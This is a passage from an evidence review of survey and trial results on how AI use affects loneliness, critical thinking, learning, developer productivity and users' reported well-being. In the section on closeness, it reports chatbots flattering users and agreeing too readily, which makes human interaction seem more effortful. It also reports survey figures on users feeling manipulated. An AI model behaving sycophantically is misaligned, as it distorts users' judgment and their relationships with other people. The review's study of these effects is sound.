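Two other findings don't fully fit the idea that AI displaces other people. If it did, the heaviest daily users should benefit most from stopping, but the effect on loneliness was no larger for them. It was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of long-term users' routines, so stopping disrupts more of their day. That is possible, but people who joined early may also differ from later users in age, work or personality.

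The lack of a link with daily use also casts doubt on the most common reading of the trial by Fang and colleagues, that heavy use causes loneliness. Heavy users in that trial were lonelier, but if heavy use were the cause, heavy users should benefit most from stopping. Lonely people may instead choose to chat more, which would explain both results.

At the follow-up, two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely than the others, and the gap had grown to 0.16 standard deviations. Its members said they were using AI less than the others, but ChatGPT records from the participants who shared them showed no clear difference. The group may have stayed less lonely because its members had got into the habit of asking people for things. Who replied could also explain the result, since only 442 of the original 625 participants completed the loneliness questions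 at this stage.

### How far the evidence supports the 69%

Of the four explanations, displacement now has the best experimental support for ordinary use of AI, mainly because of the trial by Zhao and colleagues. The 69% of adults are therefore probably right about the direction. But a shift of 0.10 to 0.18 standard deviations fits "somewhat" far better than "a lot", the answer 33% chose, and no trial so far has found an effect that large.

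The evidence is best for the time people spend with others, or at least for how many people they deal with, and thinner for closeness. People who gave up AI felt slightly better supported, but it is unclear whether they enjoyed their interactions more. A bot could also affect closeness by making other people seem harder work. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying over Time* (Ibrahim et al., 2026) reports this effect for chatbots that flatter and agree too readily. A friend who disagrees may come to seem unpleasant by comparison. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users said their bot at times agrees with them too much.

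For the small group who use AI mainly for company, the findings are more mixed. A companion bot can comfort someone for an evening, but in the Canadian trial it didn't make students less lonely over two weeks. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Living with AI Companions* that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with people. People chose how long to keep using their companions, so this could also partly reflect who keeps using them.

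All of these trials lasted a few weeks, whereas the public was making predictions about an unspecified time in the future. The long-run effect could be larger than the trials suggest. When Zhao and colleagues took AI away from one person, that person's friends and coworkers still had it. In everyday life, a man who asks AI for advice on cars instead of calling his brother also deprives his brother of a phone call, and the brother may have stopped calling too. Trials that assign individuals at random miss most of these effects between people. AI is also improving, so people may bring it questions that they now save for a doctor, a teacher or their mother.

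The effect could also turn out smaller. People who suddenly lose a tool they rely on have to ask someone for help, but before they had the tool, many of them would have used a search engine instead. People who notice that they are seeing less of their friends can also change that, as the participants who kept up their new habits may have done.

To settle the question, researchers would have to randomise whole groups of people who know each other, such as student halls or offices, and follow them for a year or more. They could then measure how a friendship changes for both people when neither needs to ask the other for help. Comparison groups are getting harder to find because 65% of adults already use LLMs every week.

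## Whether people will keep thinking for themselves

Rainie and Anderson report that 55% of American adults are not confident that people will keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information, while 15% are confident. Similarly, 50% are not confident that most people will use AI appropriately and effectively, while 15% are. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's July 2025 survey found similar pessimism about individual agency and deep thinking.

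The two questions concern different problems. A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT is using AI inappropriately but may be able to think critically. A man who believes whatever a chatbot tells him about his medication may be trying to use it properly, but he is bad at evaluating information and may always have been.

### Handing over a task or a judgment

Agency is the capacity to form one's own judgments and act on them. It depends partly on critical thinking, which means examining a claim and the evidence for it before accepting it. Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool, as people do when they write a shopping list instead of memorising it.

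Most offloading is harmless. Whether it does harm depends on what the person already knows and what they will need later. An accountant who uses a calculator still decides which numbers to add and would notice an absurd total. She may get slower at long division, but she will almost never need it. A nine-year-old who uses a calculator to avoid learning his times tables is worse off, because he won't notice when he has pressed the wrong key.

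People can also keep a skill but lose the habit of using it. An editor who is excellent at spotting false claims may forward a chatbot's summary without reading it, even though she would find the mistakes if someone made her check.

Suppose a lab technician is offered a better-paid job in another city and asks a chatbot about it. If she asks it to compare her income after tax and rent, she is using it much like a calculator, though a less reliable one. If she asks what people tend to overlook when they move for work, she still has to decide for herself, and may decide better. But she could also ask whether to take the job, be told "yes", and accept that afternoon.

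Even then, she may still be thinking for herself. People ask their parents the same question. If she reads the bot's reasons, notices that it gave little weight to living near her sister, and turns the job down, she has used her own judgment. She hasn't if she would have done whatever it told her, however well the job turns out. A reasonable test is whether she could explain her choice to her sister without mentioning the bot. A chatbot may know more than she does about salaries, but working out how much she would miss her sister is part of making the decision.

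One such decision won't destroy anyone's judgment. The risk is greater if she also asks the bot how to answer every message and whether to apologise after every argument, until making up her own mind feels like hard work.

In the May survey, 43% of LLM users said they use chatbots for major decisions, and 34% said an LLM had played a role in a career change. These answers don't show who made the decision. In Rainie's slightly more specific 2025 survey, 28% of users said an LLM had helped them seek or change jobs, and about two-thirds of that group said it had played only a minor role, which could include tidying up a CV with ChatGPT.

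### What users admit about themselves

Rainie and Anderson found that using chatbots made 51% of users feel lazy, or as if they had taken a shortcut, "at least some of the time". They also found that 39% were growing too dependent on LLMs for answers instead of thinking for themselves. The same share felt at times that they were cheating, and 22% had felt manipulated.

"At least some of the time" sounds as though it excludes people who rarely felt this way, but the 2025 totals included them:

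| Feeling when using LLMs | A lot of times, 2025 | Sometimes, 2025 | Not very often, 2025 | Total, 2025 | Total, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being lazy or taking a shortcut | 9% | 17% | 24% | 50% | 51% |
| Cheating | 5% | 12% | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| Becoming too dependent | 4% | 12% | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Being manipulated | 4% | 7% | 10% | 21% | 22% |

The 2026 totals almost certainly include "not very often" too. If they don't, the comparable 2025 figures are 26% for laziness, 17% for cheating, 16% for dependence and 11% for manipulation, and the share of people reporting each feeling roughly doubled, or more, in 16 months. It is much more likely that Elon added up the answers the same way both times and that the totals rose by 1 to 6 points.

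If the mix of answers also stayed the same, only about a quarter of users in 2026 felt lazy, and about a fifth felt too dependent, "sometimes" or more often.

Some of these feelings are poor evidence of lost skill. A man might feel lazy because ChatGPT wrote his thank-you notes, even though he can write them himself. Whether someone feels like a cheat depends partly on the rules at their school or workplace. The question about dependence comes closest to measuring a loss of independent thinking, but it only counts people who have noticed a problem. It may include some who are cutting back and miss others who have stopped thinking things through without noticing.

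People who notice a problem with AI may not use it less. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND of more than 1,200 students, from middle school to college. In the survey, 67% of students thought using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking, up from 54% in February, and 62% used AI for homework, up from 48% a few months earlier. If both figures cover the whole sample, at least 29% of students used AI for homework despite believing that it harms critical thinking. Some may have thought the harm happens mainly to other people, and others may have worried about falling behind classmates who kept using AI.

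### Whether dependence has grown

The share of users who felt too dependent rose from 33% to 39%, the largest change of the four. A significance test shows how easily chance in sampling could have produced a difference that big. It divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(deff₁ × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + deff₂ × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

In 2025, Elon put this question to 261 users, with a published design effect of 1.33. The first term under the square root is therefore 1.33 × 0.33 × 0.67/261, or about 0.00113. For the 1,163 users in 2026, with an assumed design effect of 1.4, the second term is 1.4 × 0.39 × 0.61/1,163, or about 0.00029. The square root of the sum is 0.0376, so

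z = 0.06/0.0376 ≈ 1.6

Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. If nothing had changed, a difference of 6 points or more in either direction would still occur about 11% of the time. Accounting for rounding in the published percentages doesn't make the difference significant, since even 7 points would give a z of about 1.9.

The test doesn't show that dependence stayed the same either, because the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 13.

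The 2026 survey may also have left out many of the light users counted in 2025. If 39% of regular users and 27% of light users had felt too dependent in both years, dropping the light users would by itself have raised the overall share from 33% to 39%.

### Whether people really check

Rainie and Anderson report that 66% of chatbot users say they check AI answers against sources other than LLMs, 46% compare answers from several models, and 51% have abandoned a bot because it performed badly. Yet 73% say they follow AI recommendations at least sometimes.

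People can follow a recommendation and still use good judgment, because they can check the advice before taking it. People who follow recommendations but don't check answers elsewhere are more worrying. Based on these totals, they could make up between 7% and 34% of users.

The true share who check AI answers may be below 66%. People know that checking is the responsible answer, so some will say they do it when they don't. They may also remember catching ChatGPT in an error and forget the many answers they accepted without checking. The percentages don't show how often anyone checks or whether they do it when a mistake would have serious consequences.

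People may also count weak checks as verification. Someone who searches Google to verify a chatbot's answer may read only the AI summary at the top of the results. Comparing two models is better than nothing, but models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistake. People are also most likely to check answers that look wrong, so they may miss plausible errors.

Studies that observe behaviour can avoid some of these problems. The SOFX news item *Researchers Say AI Triggers ‘Cognitive Surrender’ as Users Abandon Critical Thinking* (2026) describes research in which people gave up critical thinking in favour of a machine's answers. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) provides a less direct example. In its first pilot study, 35% of the online workers assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. These were paid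 workers who wanted to finish a task, so the figures are weak evidence about the public, but they show why it's risky to rely on what people say about their use of AI.

### What happens when the AI is taken away

In many experiments on AI and skill, researchers let some people practise with AI and others without it, then test everyone without it. The final test measures what people have learned, rather than what they could do with the tool during practice.

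Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments with roughly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises their finding that students with unrestricted access to OpenAI's GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group on practice problems but 17% worse on an exam without AI. If the control group had averaged 60 points on that exam, the GPT-4 group would have averaged about 50.

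Other students used a version that gave hints instead of answers, which largely removed the harm, according to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026). But as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out, this doesn't show that the students with hints learned more than students without AI. The hints helped during practice but apparently made little difference afterwards.

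Liu and colleagues looked at much shorter use in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In their second experiment, 349 people had an AI assistant in a sidebar while they solved 11 fraction problems. A control group of 318 had no AI, but their sidebar showed worked solutions to some earlier problems. Both sidebars disappeared at the same point, and everyone then solved three more problems alone, so the researchers could rule out the change of screen as the cause of any difference. Across the three experiments, people who had used AI did worse afterwards and were less persistent.

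Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains* went too far in saying that ten minutes of AI use had made people dependent on it. People who have just lost a helpful tool may give up sooner because they are annoyed or see no point in struggling with a fraction that a computer could do, and they might be back to normal the next day. But persistence matters for the habit of judging for oneself, because a person who gives up sooner is also less likely to check a doubtful answer.

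### Learning to code with AI

Shen and Tamkin tested 52 working programmers. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, calls them mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. All of them knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

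The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic. In the paper, the difference is 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points rather than 17, but either would be large. The standardised difference was 0.74, so if scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance, but everyone in it finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

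The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People who worked without AI had made more mistakes while programming and had to fix them themselves, which probably gave them useful practice. This matters for independent thinking because someone who can't find errors can't check what an AI has written.

Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the AI group at work and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant:

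| How people used the AI | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
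| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, close to the score of the group without AI. So the people who used AI to understand the work seem to have lost nothing, though they didn't clearly gain anything. But they chose how to use it, and more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions. The groups are also tiny, so the 86% in the top row could easily be due to chance.

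The people in the last row, who asked a chatbot to check their work, were the slowest and scored the lowest. This is the most surprising result, because asking for a check sounds like critical thinking, but these people left the checking to the chatbot. They may also have been struggling from the start, which would explain both the requests for help and the low scores.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 55 programming students. On one task, students without AI worked for an average of 11.4 minutes and students with AI for 5.9. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those with AI. In a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line. People remember less of what they didn't type, so this alone doesn't show that the students with AI were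 worse programmers. But they also scored lower on the retention quiz as a whole.

Such results are often hard to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked AI for help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. The difference of about 11% could mean that using AI made people slower, or that people who found the puzzles hard were more likely to ask for help.

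### When AI helps people learn

Other experiments have found that AI can leave people better able to work without it. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% without help. ChatGPT's hints did at least as well as the tutors' hints, though the difference could be due to chance. Kestin and colleagues found that undergraduate physics students learned more in the short term from a carefully designed AI tutor than from active-learning classes, in which students solve problems instead of listening to a lecture.

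AI can also coach people while they do all the work themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. Their skills improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large effect.

Some trials have found little lasting effect in either direction. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes one with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, who learned to program over ten sessions. Those with an AI assistant did far better during training, by 1.67 standard deviations, but scored almost the same as the others on a test without it. A week later, the AI group did somewhat better at modifying code, though the evidence for this was marginal.

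*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the new trials. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Bastani and Alp Sungu, who both worked on the high-school experiment, were co-authors. The researchers asked instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their students. Some built tutors that answered questions with more questions, and others had students interview simulated customers or managers. The researchers randomly chose which classes would introduce the tools immediately and which would wait a term.

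They then compared the change in exam scores since earlier years between the two sets of classes. For example, if scores rose by five points in classes with the tools and by two in classes still waiting, the estimated effect would be three points. They counted only exams taken without AI, most of which were supervised and on paper. The tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Treating each class as one unit gave an estimate of 0.26.

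This contradicts the harm in the high-school experiment less than it seems to. Li and colleagues compared specially designed AI with whatever students in the waiting classes were already doing, which could presumably include using ordinary chatbots at home. Most of the instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer. That may be why the tools worked, but the trial was too small to compare designs. Some of the benefit may also have come from instructors putting more thought into their courses.

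### Outside the classroom

People who use ChatGPT at home usually have no instructor to stop it from giving them the answer. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites a survey of U.S. college students in science and technology, which found that 54% use AI to support their own reasoning and 46% use it as a shortcut to answers. If that is roughly right, the harmful and the helpful results each apply to many students.

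*Faster Completion, Less Learning* analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, covering almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Some of the mathematics problems were easier than others to hand to a chatbot, and students were supervised only some of the time. Any effect of chatbots on how students worked should therefore be greatest on the problems that were easier to hand over, when students were unsupervised. The study concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained from them. The students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the evidence for cause and effect is weaker than in a trial, but it reflects how they normally work.

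Almost all of this research is about people learning something new, but the 55% figure in the Elon survey is about an ability people already have. A 50-year-old who has spent decades reading contracts is unlikely to forget how because a chatbot summarises them for her, though she may stop reading them. Shen and Tamkin cite surveys that link frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking and less mental effort, but this may be because people who dislike mental effort use AI more.

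The worry is therefore better founded for young people, who may never acquire some skills, than for adults who already have them. Adults seem more likely to lose the habit of checking answers than the ability to check them. Better AI could weaken that habit further, because people have little reason to keep checking answers that nearly always turn out to be right.

Newer tools may also leave people with less thinking to do. The programmers Shen and Tamkin studied had to work out what to ask, and some spent several minutes on a single question, which probably helped them learn. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of knowledge to be greater with AI agents, which require fewer questions from the user. An agent could find the lab technician a job, compare the offers and draft her acceptance, and she would only have to approve it.

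## What users say they gain

Rainie and Anderson write in their subtitle that AI users "report some satisfaction and useful outcomes". "Satisfaction" could mean that people like a chatbot, that it gave them something useful, or that they are better off because of it. A man may love talking to Gemini about football every evening without getting anything useful from it. A woman who strongly dislikes ChatGPT's cheerful tone may still get a good cover letter from it, but she would be worse off if that useful letter got her a job she hates.

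Elon asked users directly about satisfaction in January 2025. Rainie reported that 76% were satisfied with the overall performance of LLMs, though only 25% were very satisfied. Another 15% were dissatisfied and 9% didn't know. Satisfaction was also 76% for the completeness of answers and 70% for their accuracy. Only 47% were satisfied with how carefully LLMs follow human ethics, and 28% were unsure. Only 4% of users paid for a subscription themselves, while 16% had one that somebody else paid for.

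The 2026 survey probably didn't repeat the question about satisfaction. Rainie and Anderson's summary gives no figure for it, and although the summary refers to a chart on every page from 6 to 21, none of those charts covers it. The subtitle's mention of satisfaction seems to be based on answers about useful results, such as the 88% of users who said they learn something new from AI at least some of the time. Rainie and Anderson also write that users credited bots with inspiring better creative work, giving better advice than family or friends might have, and helping them prepare for difficult conversations.

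### Improved, worsened or neither

The survey asked users how AI had affected eight of their traits. The last column below is 100% minus the other two, so it includes people who didn't know.

| Trait | Improved | Worsened | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation to learn new skills | 52% | 5% | 43% |
| Written communication | 49% | 6% | 45% |
| Creativity | 45% | 8% | 47% |
| Critical thinking | 42% | 8% | 50% |
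| Decision-making | 39% | 6% | 55% |
| Self-confidence | 37% | 7% | 56% |
| Leadership | 24% | 5% | 71% |
| Social skills | 18% | 9% | 73% |

The only majority in the table is the 52% for motivation to learn, and with a margin of error of 3.4 points, the true figure could be below half. For critical thinking, as many users reported neither a gain nor a loss as reported one or the other.

Most of the improvements were probably modest. In January 2025, Elon University asked users about six effects, with "improved a lot" and "improved somewhat" as separate answers. For each effect, 9% to 15% of users chose "a lot", about a fifth to a third of those who reported any improvement. If the same pattern held in 2026, about one user in seven would say AI had greatly increased their motivation to learn.

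In 2025, users gave the highest ratings to productivity (54% improved, 4% worsened) and time spent on annoying tasks (51% improved, 4% worsened). Neither is among the eight traits in the 2026 results. Creativity is in both, and its ratings changed little, from 42% improved and 6% worsened in 2025 to 45% and 8% in 2026. Sampling error could easily explain the difference.

"Improved" is also ambiguous. A user who says AI has improved his written communication may mean that he now writes better, or that his emails are better because ChatGPT drafts them, in which case his own writing may be getting worse.

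In *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed students at Dartmouth College, graduating high-school seniors and U.S. college students more broadly, and 92% of students agreed that using AI is harmful to writing. In the Elon survey, only 6% of users said AI had worsened their written communication. The two results are compatible. The students were judging a general statement, and many may have been thinking of other people's writing, since they reported far more misuse of AI by their peers than by themselves. Learning to write is also a large part of why students are at college, whereas an office worker may care only whether an email is clear.

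### How AI makes users feel

Rainie and Anderson also gave users a list of emotions and asked how often they felt each one about AI. These are the shares who answered "always" or "very often":

| Emotion | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Curious | 45% |
| Smart | 32% |
| Optimistic | 28% |
| Empowered | 23% |
| Anxious | 13% |
| Threatened | 9% |
| Obsolete | 7% |
| Useless | 5% |

Pleasant feelings were more common than unpleasant ones, but no feeling on the list was frequent for a majority. Curiosity, the most common, isn't clearly a benefit, since people can also be curious about something they fear. The feelings also may not come from using a chatbot, because the report's heading refers to reactions "while using AI" but its text describes how people feel when they think about AI. Someone who gets on well with Claude might still feel anxious when reading about layoffs.

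These figures count only frequent feelings, so they aren't comparable with the 51% of users who felt lazy at least occasionally. If Elon University had also counted occasional feelings, anxiety would have been well above 13% and curiosity well above 45%.

Few users say they often feel "obsolete" or "useless." These two items are the closest the published results come to measuring whether users feel a loss of purpose themselves.

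### Illness, work and money

Many users have turned to LLMs for help with important parts of their lives. Rainie asked in 2025 whether an LLM had "ever helped" in five areas and, if so, whether its role was major or minor. The 2026 figures from Rainie and Anderson cover similar areas but don't separate the two:

| Area | Major role, 2025 | Any role, 2025 | Any role, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness or medical condition | 9% | 37% | 49% |
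| Job skills | 12% | 41% | 44% |
| Changing jobs or career | 9% | 28% | 34% |
| Major financial decision | 7% | 25% | 29% |
| Where to live | 6% | 18% | 17% |

In 2025, about a quarter of the people an LLM had helped with a medical condition said it had played a major role. At the same rate, about 12% of users in 2026 would say so. The percentages are of all users, including people who had no illness to manage and no plans to move, so the share who used an LLM must be higher among those who faced each decision.

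Only the rise for medical conditions is clearly too large to be sampling error. The rise for career changes just passes the usual significance test if the figure is 34%, but not if it is 31%, as on the center's web page. Even the rise for medical conditions may partly reflect a change in who counted as a user. If 49% of regular users had received help with a medical condition in both years, the 2025 total would be 37% only if 24% of light users had received it. That is possible, but it would mean light users were only half as likely as regular users to have had such help.

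An LLM can help someone manage an illness without replacing their doctor. A man with diabetes might ask it to explain a blood test, plan a week of meals or list questions for his next appointment. That may be why so many people accept such help while being wary of AI in the clinic. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June, found that 60% were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Most didn't want AI to work without human oversight.

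These answers don't show whether the help was any good. Elon asked users about harm in 2025. In one half of the sample, 23% said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision because they relied on wrong information from an LLM, though more than half of them said it hadn't happened very often. In the other half, 17% said using LLMs had hurt their emotional or physical health. People can only report the mistakes they know about, so the true share who were misled could be higher.

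### Whether the models are smarter than their users

According to Rainie and Anderson, 56% of users think AI models are smarter than them, up from 49% in early 2025. If Elon defined users the same way both times, the rise is narrowly statistically significant (z ≈ 2.2).

Some users may have noticed that the models got better. In the 2025 survey, 26% said the models they used were a lot smarter than themselves, 23% said a little smarter, 18% about as smart and 20% less smart. "Smarter" could mean having better judgment, or it could mean knowing more law and chemistry, which few people would dispute that the models do.

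Users seem much less impressed by chatbots' ideas. Only 8% said chatbots' ideas are better than their own much of the time, 31% said some of the time, and 30% said at least a small amount of the time.

These answers add up to 4 points less than the published total of 73%. The gap is more likely to be a mistake than a stronger answer left out of the summary. In 2025, Rainie used the same three answers, with no stronger option, for six questions about people's favourite LLM, and every total was within a point of the sum of the answers. The share who follow AI recommendations at least sometimes is also 73%, so somebody may have copied the wrong total.

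Even if the missing 4 points belong with the stronger answers, at most 43% of users think chatbots have better ideas at least some of the time. So at least 13% think the models are smarter than themselves but rarely or never have better ideas. That makes sense if they think of a chatbot as a very well-read assistant who knows little about their lives.

### Feeling faster and being faster

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them, even in their own profession. The best-known evidence is a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the design from the paper's abstract. Sixteen experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers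 mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

*93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports that the developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but thought it had cut their time by 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so AI may have slowed them only slightly, but even a 2% slowdown would mean they were wrong to think they had saved time.

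The trial doesn't show why they misjudged it. Perhaps the work felt quicker because it was easier, and waiting for an answer didn't feel like working. If so, they mistook enjoying the product for getting a useful result.

The trial is now old evidence about AI tools themselves. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that METR began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the other 47 took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the others.

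The true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

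Becker and colleagues think AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. If so, developers who say AI makes them faster may now be right. It is less clear whether they are right about how much faster, because Becker and colleagues don't report how fast the developers thought they had been this time, and they warn that such estimates "can be quite unreliable".

Developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI. They made these predictions before learning whether they could use AI.

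People have more reason to feel helped by newer models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Everyone worked on the same task, so participants couldn't withhold the tasks best suited to AI. However, the pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much time AI saves overall.

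Reported time savings, by contrast, fell over the same period. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI. Real savings may have shrunk as people spent more time correcting what AI produced. Developers may also have forgotten how long tasks used to take, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. If a self-reported benefit can fall that far in a year while the tools improve, it is a poor measure of how useful the tools are.

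### Which self-ratings deserve more trust

The developers in METR's study had an easier question to answer than the users in the Elon survey. They were estimating time on work they had just done, in a job they knew well. A user who says AI has improved her critical thinking has to compare how she thinks now with how she would think if she had never used it.

Users can judge some of their own traits better than others. A user who says she feels more motivated to learn, or more confident, is probably right about the feeling, even if it came from a new job and not ChatGPT. But people can't observe the quality of their own decisions as directly, and a chatbot that writes fluently and agrees with them could make their thinking feel better than it is. The figures for motivation (52%) and self-confidence (37%) are therefore more believable than those for critical thinking (42%) and decision-making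 (39%).

The METR result isn't a reason to dismiss all the gains, however. The developers knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from early-2025 AI. Someone who struggles to write a formal letter in English has much more to gain, and can see that AI helped when the landlord finally replies.

People can get better results with AI and still lose some ability to work without it. In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people who had practised fractions with AI later solved 57% of the test problems without it and skipped 20%. People who had practised alone solved 73% and skipped 11%. The second experiment had better controls and found a smaller gap, with solve rates of 71% for the AI group and 77% for those who practised alone. During practice, people in the AI groups could still have truthfully said that the AI was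 helping them.

### Whether users are better off

In the published 2026 questions, Elon did not ask users whether AI had made their lives better. Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing this in a trial in which they paid people to give up AI for two weeks. They found no clear effect on participants' mood or general well-being. If AI were making its regular users much happier, they should have felt worse without it. But two weeks is too short to measure slower benefits, such as a better-managed illness or a new career.

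Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) compared about 2,000 users of Claude. Their wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used it, and it also varied with how intentionally they used it. This fits the experiments on learning, in which asking a chatbot to explain something had very different results from asking it to do the work.

The study can't show that a more deliberate approach makes people happier, because people who are already doing well may find it easier to use AI deliberately. Someone who is exhausted and behind on rent is more likely to paste in the whole problem and accept whatever comes back. Anthropic also sells access to Claude, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that the amount of use matters less. A study of current users would also miss people who tried Claude and gave it up, perhaps because it did them no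 good.

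## Why satisfied users and a worried public can coexist

In the May survey, far more users said AI had improved their critical thinking than said it had worsened it. Yet more than half of all adults were not confident that other people will keep the ability to think critically. Rainie and Anderson describe a country where people are embracing AI and benefiting from it but are deeply anxious about where it will lead.

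The two sets of answers need not conflict. The favourable ones come from users describing themselves now, while the fearful ones come from all adults predicting what will happen to people in general. A bookkeeper can think that ChatGPT has improved her letters and still expect it to leave the next generation of schoolchildren unable to write their own.

People may also picture different amounts of AI when they think about the present and the future. Only 18% of adults told Rainie and Anderson that AI already heavily influences their daily routine, while another 45% expected it to within five years. Even if everyone in the 18% used AI weekly, they would make up only about 28% of weekly users. Most users are therefore rating a tool that plays a fairly small part in their lives, and many of them expect that part to grow.

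### Whether the worried people are mostly non-users

The May figures show that many people who use AI also fear its effects. Weekly users made up 65% of adults, and 69% of adults expected AI to weaken human bonds. Even if all of the other 35% expected this, the remaining 34 points must have come from weekly users, so at least about half of them (34 out of 65, or 52%) expected weaker bonds. The same calculation for purpose gives at least 45%. The true shares are probably higher, since some of the other 35% must have been hopeful.

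The Imagining the Digital Future Center published users' answers separately in its October 2026 survey on work. The last column of the table estimates everyone else's answers, assuming that 65% of adults were past-week users, as in May.

| Expectation | Past-week users | All adults | Everyone else (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 80% | 83% | 89% |
| Most jobs will pay too little for a decent lifestyle | 65% | 68% | 74% |
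| People will lose purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful | 61% | 65% | 72% |
| AI will make it harder for workers to flourish | 30% | 34% | 41% |
| AI will make it easier for workers to flourish | 30% | 26% | 19% |

Non-users seem to be gloomier than users by about 10 points. Comparing users with all adults hides most of this difference, because most adults are users. Still, a majority of users agreed with each of the first three statements. If all adults had answered as users did, the national figures for those statements would have been only 3 or 4 points lower.

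People who use AI more might be more hopeful about it. In October 2025, SSRS asked 977 adults whether increased use of AI in society will make people better or worse at four things. The 37% who said they interact with AI every day were more hopeful than the public about its effect on practical abilities. According to Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025), 46% of daily users thought AI will make people better at solving problems, compared with 36% of all adults. For making difficult decisions, the figures were 39% and 26%.

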